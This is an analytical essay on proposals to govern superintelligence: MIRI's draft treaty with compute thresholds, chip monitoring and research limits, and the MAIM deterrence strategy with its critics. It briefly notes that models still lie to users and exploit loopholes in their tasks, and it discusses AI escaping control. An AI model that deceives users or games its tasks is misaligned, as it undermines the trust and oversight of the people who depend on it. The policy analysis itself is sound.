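MIRI thinks nothing short of a pause is acceptable, while Amodei calls one infeasible and undesirable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes what a pause would require. It came out in November 2025, and the conference version followed in July 2026. It contains a draft agreement in fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The four call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

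MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same articles and thresholds but presents them as one example of an agreement. So MIRI as an organization wants an international ban on building superintelligence, while its staff offer the details as an illustration.

### Which training runs the agreement would stop

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it bans anyone from building it. Nobody could enforce that rule directly, because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system. The working rules therefore depend on the size of the run:

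- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and get it approved.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the run is illegal.

A company that wanted to train a small chatbot with 10^23 FLOP would first give its code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's administrative arm. An American and a Chinese inspector would visit the data center to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and each would have to consent in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

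Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They could also train these models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. A ban on using existing models would fail because anyone can download the weights of many of them.

The 10^24 FLOP limit is very low. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and a run at the limit costs around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities, but a developer only learns what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late. An inspector can estimate compute before the run starts. And because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a much better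 model by the time an agreement takes effect. MIRI admits the limit is still a gamble, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence.

### How fast 1,000 chips reach the limits

Enforcement gets harder the faster a small cluster can cross the line. Take 1,000 H100s, each doing about 2×10^15 low-precision operations per second, and MIRI's assumption of 50% utilization:

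1,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.5 = 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 2.8 hours and 10^24 in just under 12 days. At 40% utilization the times are 3.5 hours and 14.5 days. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, they are 5.6 hours and 23 days at 50% utilization. The draft counts every operation in the format the developer uses, so switching to lower precision wouldn't make a run look smaller.

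The draft does the same calculation for other cluster sizes and adds a schedule for registering them:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

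For most cluster sizes, authorities would register a cluster shortly before it could finish a banned run. But the last row doesn't match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

The 1,000-chip clusters in the table are the most worrying. The draft says authorities could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find clusters of 10,000, but that it is unclear whether they could find clusters of 1,000. A government that hid a 1,000-chip cluster and ran it for a year could do about 3×10^25 FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-4. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how good the algorithms were by then.

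### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or connected by a fast network, would have to keep them in a declared facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university lab owns, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

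To find undeclared chips, authorities would compare declarations with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Satellites can spot the transmission lines that a very large cluster needs. Aluminum smelters need similar lines, so the draft suggests inspecting all of them in case someone has converted one into a secret data center. To find clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, the authorities would rely more on informants, sting operations and offers to buy the hardware. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

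Article VII covers what the declared chips may do. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, which would leave the chips useful for customers but poor at training. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to check the results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would have to be on site at least until chips could monitor themselves reliably, which is two to five years away by the draft's estimate. Military and intelligence data centers would get less intrusive checks, which may be necessary for any deal but also makes them the obvious place to cheat.

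The plan focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That assumption has since become less plausible. According to the draft, if running models could speed it up substantially, governments would also have to control how people use them, which is harder and more invasive. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up the development of its successors, an agreement signed today would need much stricter checks on the use of existing models than those in the draft.

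### Limits on research

A cap on training compute alone wouldn't stop AI capabilities from advancing, because algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, the clusters inspectors need to find shrink threefold each year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Some improvements come all at once, such as the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, which by one estimate cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few special chips.

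The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites, which would make violations easier to hide. The technical body would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Bans would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal.

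To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, monitor whether and where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. The draft estimates that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

The precedents include the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. The four concede that the Supreme Court has never clearly tested the doctrine. Nuclear secrecy also covers a narrower subject than machine learning, which tens of millions of people know at least a little about. The four dislike this part of their plan and hope it can stay narrow, but they leave the hardest question, which research counts, to the technical body.

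### Two governments in charge

The agreement would have an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. All its decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto the technical body. The technical body's head could tighten thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries could join the agreement and attend review conferences, but only the council could amend the text. The council could also admit new members.

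An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an international agency with a 15-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the other countries. Most decisions would need only a majority. The later draft gives the two leading AI powers far more control, on the grounds that no agreement works without them and that each would insist on using its own intelligence services to check the other.

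Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. If Washington suspected a secret data center in China, it could request a challenge inspection, but Beijing could veto it. Only if the council approved the inspection would China have to admit inspectors, within 24 hours of the decision. The United States would learn something from a veto and could still act on its own evidence. Under the 15-seat version, a majority could have ordered the inspection.

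A violator could face sanctions, then cyberattacks on its AI projects, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers. The country that acts must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the others agree not to retaliate. The threat works like MAIM, except that a treaty defines when sabotage is legitimate. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but few governments would feel free to do so, because during that year they would have to give up or disable all their large clusters and chip-making equipment.

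### The argument for a global halt

The case for accepting all this has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and building one without knowing how could kill everyone.
2. Regulators can't tell which advanced systems are safe, so licensing wouldn't prevent this.
3. If one country stops alone, another will soon catch up and continue.
4. The world therefore needs a halt that covers every country, with checks that don't depend on trust, until the problem is solved.

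To support its claim about alignment, the draft points out that developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, which are much easier problems than controlling something smarter than its makers. It also argues that the halt makes sense even for people who are less worried, because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and societies take strong measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

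The best objection is that AI could do much of the alignment research, so a short slowdown would be enough and a long halt would take away the most useful tool. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, hopes for a period when AI systems can speed up safety research but can't yet overpower people. He values restraint mainly as a way to extend that period, and doubts that the world could sustain a long global halt.

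The draft replies that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problem, while stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous themselves. Developers would need early systems that are either already aligned or controllable enough to do honest work, and the draft calls both unlikely. This is a good reason not to rely on their help, but it doesn't show that people would do better without it. The halt could even slow alignment research, because the technical body might ban techniques that make models both better behaved and more useful. To avoid this, the exceptions for safety work would have to be generous. Nobody has good evidence on how far alignment research can get using only existing models.

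Amodei and the Existential Risk Observatory would dispute the claim about regulators. Their plans for testing models and blocking dangerous ones don't require proof that a model is perfectly safe. The draft answers that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so tests might find them only after a company has trained the model. By then, someone could steal the model, or the company could already be using it.

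That answer is fairly strong against Amodei's plan, which lets frontier training continue. But the halt relies on regulators too. The technical body would have to recognize worrying capabilities in medium-sized models, where a mistake should matter less. It would also eventually have to judge that alignment is solved, or the halt could never end. The draft's position is that regulators can't certify advanced AI yet and shouldn't have to during a race.

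Amodei would also say that a leader can slow down alone while its lead lasts. The draft estimates that if the United States stopped by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are close to Amodei's own, so this dispute also depends on how much time alignment needs.

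The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence would also stop only the United States, so by MIRI's reasoning it would gain about six months by itself. It could still serve as the American part of an international deal, since the draft agreement requires every member to pass domestic laws against the training it bans. But the bill's pause would end when Congress or an agency finished writing rules, while the draft would keep its limits until the underlying danger had passed.

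### Countries that stay outside or cheat

An obvious objection to a global halt is that some country will refuse to join, so cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones got ahead. MIRI concedes that countries outside the agreement would cause further problems. Researchers might move to them, their companies could undercut those that follow the rules, and member countries could use them to hide forbidden work. A single successful project would defeat the purpose of the halt.

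MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined the agreement, countries outside it could hardly make or buy advanced AI chips. Their existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, and they couldn't secretly train on rented chips in member countries because inspectors would be monitoring those. Members would get benefits such as access to the coalition's computing clusters and, for poorer countries, help with the costs of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, and then, if they came close to building superintelligence, the sanctions and sabotage that the agreement permits. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest.

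This makes a good case that a small country couldn't quickly catch up. MIRI admits that better algorithms there could eventually erase the coalition's advantage in chips, although it thinks that would take many years. Its historical examples are less reassuring. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered crippling sanctions, but it still got nuclear weapons. The draft says that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and by that standard the nonproliferation regime failed.

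Cheating by China or the United States is the more serious danger, because they would have most of the chips. MIRI has written a separate reply to this objection, and the draft relies on inspectors, whistleblowers and each side's spies to detect cheating. The draft also mentions stronger options that are not in the agreement's text, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently shut off each other's clusters. The four don't claim that any of this is certain to work, and they write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

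### Stopping chip production instead

An October 2026 proposal would take the simpler approach of ending production of chips that can train models. The MIRI draft discusses a wider ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case inspectors can't track new chips or prevent smuggling. It also discusses decommissioning existing chips.

The main advantage is a longer breakout time, the period between a country's decision to break the rules and its success. A country that keeps its data centers could start a forbidden run the day it withdrew. The draft estimates that if nobody had AI chips or the factories to make them, a violator might need a decade or more to build them, which would give others time to intervene. Checking a production ban would also be easier than checking how millions of chips are used, since only a few plants make the advanced ones.

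But stopping production alone would leave the existing chips in use, so for several years inspectors would still need most of the monitoring system. The world would also lose the benefits of new chips for permitted uses. That loss would be smaller under the October proposal if manufacturers could make chips that run models but can't train them. That restriction probably wouldn't hold against a determined government, for the same reasons that apply to other on-chip limits.

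The MIRI draft would keep chips and monitor them, an approach it describes as a balance between effectiveness and political viability. It would also let the Executive Council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand the supply modestly, but prevent countries from stockpiling.

### What the plan centralizes

In the draft, "chip centralization" means consolidating chips, not putting AI development in one organization. Governments need not own the chips, and any number of companies could train models using less than 10^24 FLOP. However, the commentary mentions that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property in return for compensation, so some owners might lose their chips.

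The halt could also protect today's leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep models that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and no newcomer could legally train an equivalent. Companies could still compete on price and applications, and free models with public weights would remain, but the ranking at the top would hardly change during the halt.

Political authority would become much more concentrated. Two governments would decide how much compute anyone in the world may use for training and which AI research is legal. Their inspectors could refuse any medium-sized training run in any member country.

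MIRI acknowledges that its draft agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism through centralized infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. It argues that the current course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, with almost no public oversight and few ways to remove them. The agreement would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared by several countries.

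This comparison is persuasive only if someone could control a superintelligence. MIRI thinks that is unlikely with present methods, and an AI that nobody controls is no use to a dictator. MIRI's stronger reason for accepting the authoritarian risk is the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is decades away, or that alignment will be fairly easy, would see much less justification for the surveillance. One of the two governments that would share control is also already authoritarian, and the safeguards are weakest there, where they matter most.

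### How the halt could end

The agreement has no expiry date, and the announcement of the report says that the halt could last decades. But MIRI doesn't want it to be permanent. The draft's last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely. It suggests several conditions for lifting the limits:

- a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success
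- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

With the last condition, the plan to stop development begins to resemble a plan to centralize it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats this condition as a unified international project, with everyone else still under the original limits. Those running the project could balance safety against progress without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. By the definitions used here, it would be a single project that begins with a legal monopoly on large training runs.

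Finke overstates the project's role by calling it one of the necessary conditions in MIRI's plan. The draft says that the conditions "may include" it and that the details remain open to debate. "Globally monitored" could also describe several national or private projects under the same inspectors. So the draft permits centralization at the end of the halt, and perhaps leans toward it, but doesn't require it.

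Finke doubts the condition would work well. States rarely want to create an international project that might become powerful compared with any single member state, so the condition might never be met. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the halt in force for everyone by refusing. Finke rates the condition easy to verify but poor on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty, and only moderate as a sign that the danger has passed.

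Finke's own recommendation doesn't need a joint project. The limits would last five years, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume. If the members couldn't agree on the organization's conditions for resuming by then, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. None of the past treaties Finke surveys specifies how to tell when its purpose has been achieved, so there is little precedent.

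A fixed term is easier for a government to accept, but Finke points out that companies expecting the limits to end could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as they did. The MIRI draft says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Under Finke's plan, one major power could refuse to renew the limits, and the race would resume whether or not anyone had solved alignment. MIRI's Executive Council decides by consensus, so a single reluctant power could keep the limits in place after they had stopped being useful.

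The two plans also have different withdrawal rules. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, so that members aren't overtaken by a rival outside the agreement, which might build a frontier data center in about that time. MIRI's twelve-month notice period gives inspectors time to remove the departing country's chips, and is meant to ensure that nobody leaves with the means to build superintelligence. This makes MIRI's version safer if countries comply, but harder for any major power to sign.

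## Deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction

MIRI's draft agreement would authorize sabotaging another country's data centers only as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect powerful states to threaten such sabotage even without a treaty, and they think the threat could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, when the paper came out.

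*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain lasting dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

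MAIM is the deterrence part of a three-part strategy and is aimed at rival great powers. Nonproliferation, another part, is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, by tracking where each chip is and stopping smugglers. This approach, which they call compute security, relies on much the same location checks and on-chip features that CNAS has proposed. AI companies would also have to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse into their models.

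Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. One recommendation is to make more AI chips in the United States, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply.

Deterrence has received most of the attention. In the early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at RAND and is one of MAIM's main critics, calls it the linchpin of the strategy.

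### The argument for MAIM

The argument has six steps:

1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A state that lost control of a superintelligence could destroy other countries along with itself.
3. A rival's attempt to build one therefore threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control.
4. States can sabotage such a project with means they already have.
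5. They will therefore threaten to do so, and will carry out the threat if they have to.
6. A state that expects this will not make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who also works at the Center for AI Safety, defend these steps against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They write that the danger in the first step comes less from any particular weapon than from how fast the leading state could invent new ones, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. A promise from Washington to use its superintelligence peacefully, for example, would not make Russia feel safe.

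A small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research on better AI with no human involvement. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* doubts that any state would get that far ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming gap. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so neither side can prove its case. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces MAIM to three claims and gives about 70% credence to the first, which concerns how badly China would expect to fare if the United States built superintelligence alone.

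The second step matters because it applies even among allies. If people barely supervise a recursion, an ally also has reason to worry, and no promise of peaceful use would remove that worry.

The evidence for the fourth step is that frontier AI depends on a few chip makers and on data centers too large and hot to hide easily, and that most labs have lax security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe possible responses ranging from covert interference to open cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers.

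As Wildeford and Delaney explain, the last step also assumes that China prefers the risk of war to American domination, and that the United States prefers giving up some AI development to a war with China. If American leaders thought that China was bluffing, or that winning was worth a war, they would go ahead anyway.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing an emerging standoff, not advocating attacks on data centers. But they also recommend ways to preserve the standoff, and Hendrycks and Khoja later called it the best available option. So MAIM is both a prediction about how states will behave and advice about what they should do, and the prediction could be right even if the advice is bad.

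### Why they oppose an AI Manhattan Project

Some American analysts want a national project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before anyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this would provoke hostile countermeasures and undermine the security it was meant to provide. In their view, the plan works only if China stands by while the United States either gains permanent dominance or loses control of the superintelligence, and no government would do that.

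*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short case for MAIM published in TIME, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers to stop a Chinese bid for supremacy, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might respond to an American bid in the same way.

This argument against bids for monopoly applies no matter who owns the data center. Beijing would have as much reason to sabotage an intelligence recursion at a private American company as one run by the government, and much less reason to sabotage a government project that avoided recursion and admitted Chinese inspectors. A crash program is especially provocative because its purpose is obvious, whereas a company training a better chatbot can plausibly say its aim is commercial.

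### What would keep the standoff stable

Left alone, the standoff could easily turn into a war, so the strategy includes ways to make it safer. States would agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that a rival could back down after a minor act of sabotage. They would hold talks to clarify which AI projects they consider intolerable. They would also let each other monitor their data centers, for example by verifying the location of chips and carrying out inspections partly with AI.

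The least intuitive recommendation is that states should avoid hardening their AI projects too heavily against sabotage. A rival might interpret even defensive measures at a data center as a sign that its owner was preparing a bid for dominance and wanted to be safe from the consequences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

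Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect the standoff to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it will delay the most dangerous development for some years, until states can replace the standoff with an arrangement that is easier to verify.

### How many developers MAIM allows

MAIM is not centralization by the definitions used here, because it assumes several competing powers and is meant to stop any of them from gaining a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their strategy "multipolar", and within the United States they favor light-touch law over nationalizing AI companies. They say little about how many companies a country should have, and their argument does not depend on the number.

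The strategy combines several of the other options. Compute security is a form of monitoring, and keeping chips from rogue actors is a form of exclusion, like export controls. Deterrence comes close to a partial halt because it would stop every state from starting an intelligence recursion, but with rivals enforcing it instead of a law. *Against racing to AGI* doesn't count MAIM as racing, on the grounds that mutual deterrence slows down both sides.

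MAIM could still require much more government control over private labs. If China threatened to sabotage any American attempt at recursive AI self-improvement, Washington would need to know what every American lab was doing and be able to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, notes that the regime includes limiting AI development at home as well as threatening rivals. A government could do this by placing inspectors in twenty companies. It might find two companies easier to supervise, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't call for reducing the number.

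### When the threat prevents a bid and when it causes an early attack

Whether MAIM keeps the peace depends heavily on what each state knows. Suppose that X and Y are nuclear-armed states, and that X would lose 100 if Y gained a monopoly on superintelligence. X would lose 30 by sabotaging Y's project, mostly because that might start a war, but the sabotage would certainly work if X acted in time. Every few months, X estimates the chance that Y will become unstoppable before X can check again. If X waits, it loses 100 times that chance on average, so it sabotages the project if the chance is above 30%.

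X's spies look for warning signs, such as Y's researchers no longer publishing while a large new data center fills up. Suppose the signs appear 90% of the time when Y is about to succeed, and 30% of the time when it isn't, since companies have many reasons for secrecy. If X thought beforehand that there was a 15% chance that Y was about to succeed, then after seeing the signs it should think the chance is:

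(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

Inspections would give X better information. In the table, they reduce false alarms from 30% to 5%.

| X's estimate beforehand | Source of information | What X sees | X's new estimate | What X does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Spies | Warning signs | 14% | Waits |
| 15% | Spies | Warning signs | 35% | Attacks |
| 15% | Inspections | Warning signs | 76% | Attacks |
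| 15% | Inspections | No warning signs | 2% | Waits |

Suppose Y is really years from superintelligence. In the second row, X attacks anyway, even though it thinks Y probably isn't close. This is rational because X fears waiting too long more than attacking by mistake.

Suppose Y would gain 50 from a successful bid and lose 40 if X sabotaged it. The bid is then worth 50(1 − q) − 40q to Y, where q is the chance that X catches and stops it. This is negative when q is above about 56%. If X acts on every warning sign, q is 90% and the bid is worth −31, so Y doesn't try. If X trusts Y, as in the first row, it ignores the signs and the bid succeeds.

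X has no good policy if it relies on spies alone. If it ignores the warning signs, its threat is empty, and if it acts on them, it has a 30% chance at each check of attacking a rival that has done nothing. Inspections reduce that chance to 5% without weakening the threat.

An early attack can also happen without any misjudgment. Suppose Y starts moving its data centers deep underground, where X won't be able to sabotage them. X now has to consider whether Y will ever gain a monopoly, not only whether it will do so before the next check. If X thinks the chance that Y ever will is 50%, it attacks at once, even though both states know that superintelligence is years away.

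### What a state can know about its rival

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a commentary that criticized almost every part of MAIM. One of their main objections was that neither side's intelligence about the other's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Jason Ross Arnold made the same objection at more length in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief.

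MIRI adds that a model's abilities can grow after training, as people find better ways to use it, and that a foreign government relying on spies would know less about those abilities than the developers do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The threat would have to target something else, such as ordinary industry, and states usually resist that kind of blackmail.

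Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not with MAIM in particular, and that states won't adopt verification until something forces them to. This is a fair answer to RAND, since X would be just as nervous if nobody had written about MAIM, but a weaker answer to MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with spying and develop into verification, and they could argue that a partly credible threat might win limited inspections, which would make the next threat more credible. But the early years, when X has only its spies, would be the most dangerous.

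### Where to draw the red line

Deterrence also requires both sides to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment when a rival could react, and that the process might finish before anyone responded. States could also approach the threshold for an attack in steps too small to justify one, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI's contribution to AI research grows gradually, so there might be no particular day when a state crossed the threshold.

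Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to provoke that response.

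That comparison only partly helps them. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, so the vagueness is only about how much damage is too much, but a rival may not notice when AI research is gradually automated. Amodei's proposed ban on "full" recursive self-improvement would draw nearly the same line as Hendrycks does, but an American regulator could at least send inspectors to check whether humans were still involved.

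MIRI's alternative is to set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the assembly of large clusters, which are easier to see. This would mean losing some benefits of advanced AI, a loss MIRI accepted in the draft agreement it published seven months later. Hendrycks and Khoja say that transparency could eventually support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

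Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat is credible. They think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that a state has little to lose by trying, because giving up its AI program would be about as bad for it as having a rival destroy it. In the example, if Y loses nothing to sabotage beyond the project it would otherwise have abandoned, the 40 becomes zero, and a bid is worth making for any q below 100%.

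MIRI thinks that sabotage would mostly cause delays, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis, the American and Chinese sides often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he had not seen them stop one, though he admits that the sample is small. If a state can only threaten delay, it may have to add threats against targets unrelated to AI, which carry a much higher risk of war.

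Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defenses instead of research and has a reason to choose less threatening kinds of development. If it hardens its project and refuses to negotiate despite several warnings, its rivals will know its intentions and can consider "sober next steps". They don't say what those steps are, but after sabotage has failed, it's hard to think of any besides the wider attacks MIRI warns about.

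### Whether the threat makes war more likely

RAND's most serious criticism is that MAIM would be profoundly destabilizing. RAND argues that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity for a critical moment that is almost impossible to recognize, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. States would fear a rival's project with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. Escalation ladders and agreed red lines would at least give states options short of war.

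Hendrycks and Khoja are right that fear would exist anyway, but a doctrine can change how readily states act on it. They hope that norms will shift until governments can easily justify sabotage in self-defense at home and abroad. Suppose this lowered X's cost of attacking from 30 to 10. X would then attack whenever it thought the chance that Y was close exceeded 10%. It would attack even in the first row of the table, where it trusts Y and sees only a 14% chance that Y is close. Making the threat more believable in this way would also make mistaken attacks more common, unless inspections improved too.

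### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD because it makes attacking first the normal response to a threat. During the Cold War, neither side could gain from striking first, so both could wait, but under MAIM waiting can be fatal.

Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They say they used MAD to explain the idea and that their argument rests on features of AI. In their view, MAIM doesn't require retaliation or knowledge of who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project is a deterrent by itself. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. This makes their position consistent, but it means the long nuclear peace is not evidence for MAIM. The comparison to Iran is also limited, because Iran, unlike the United States and China, has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

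In a September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth doubts that AI will produce the stability of the Cold War, when two rational players faced the same choice repeatedly and learned to live with each other. He thinks the AI race is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

In *We're all going to die?*, from October, a political scientist also doubts that nuclear theory applies and asks whether anyone can deter an AI. Hendrycks could correctly reply that MAIM is meant to deter the governments that build AI, but this means the threat is no use once a system has escaped. The essay also discusses the late Nathan Sears, who argued that treating threats to the whole species as matters of national security can make them worse. Step two of the argument for MAIM describes such a threat, and MAIM responds by having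 states threaten each other.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make its society and its AI infrastructure hard to damage, by measures such as dispersing, concealing and defending data centers. This resembles the strategy of his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Karl Mueller. Mueller also co-wrote the 2025 commentary.

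Hendrycks and Khoja reject this approach to data centers because they think an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic, as in the example, where X attacks as soon as Y begins to dig. Mazarr would say that X's loss of 100 is too high. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and with years between a discovery and its use in a weapon or a factory, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. If X stood to lose only 20 from falling behind, it would never accept a loss of 30 to attack, however suspicious it was, and Y could harden its data centers safely.

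Their disagreement therefore depends mostly on how sudden the transition will be and what governments believe about it. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden leap, and that Chinese officials, according to most reports, saw the competition as gradual. Since then, Amodei has reported a sharp acceleration in AI progress. According to *We're all going to die?*, China's state security minister wrote this autumn that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Fear of cyberattacks differs from fear of being dominated, but it would raise X's estimate before its spies reported anything.

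## Arguments for and against a single AI project

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) oppose a national push for superintelligence because rivals would try to sabotage it. Other people think it is more dangerous to leave several companies racing each other, and would replace them with one project. The word "centralization" covers both plans to win a race and plans to end it.

### Who has proposed one project

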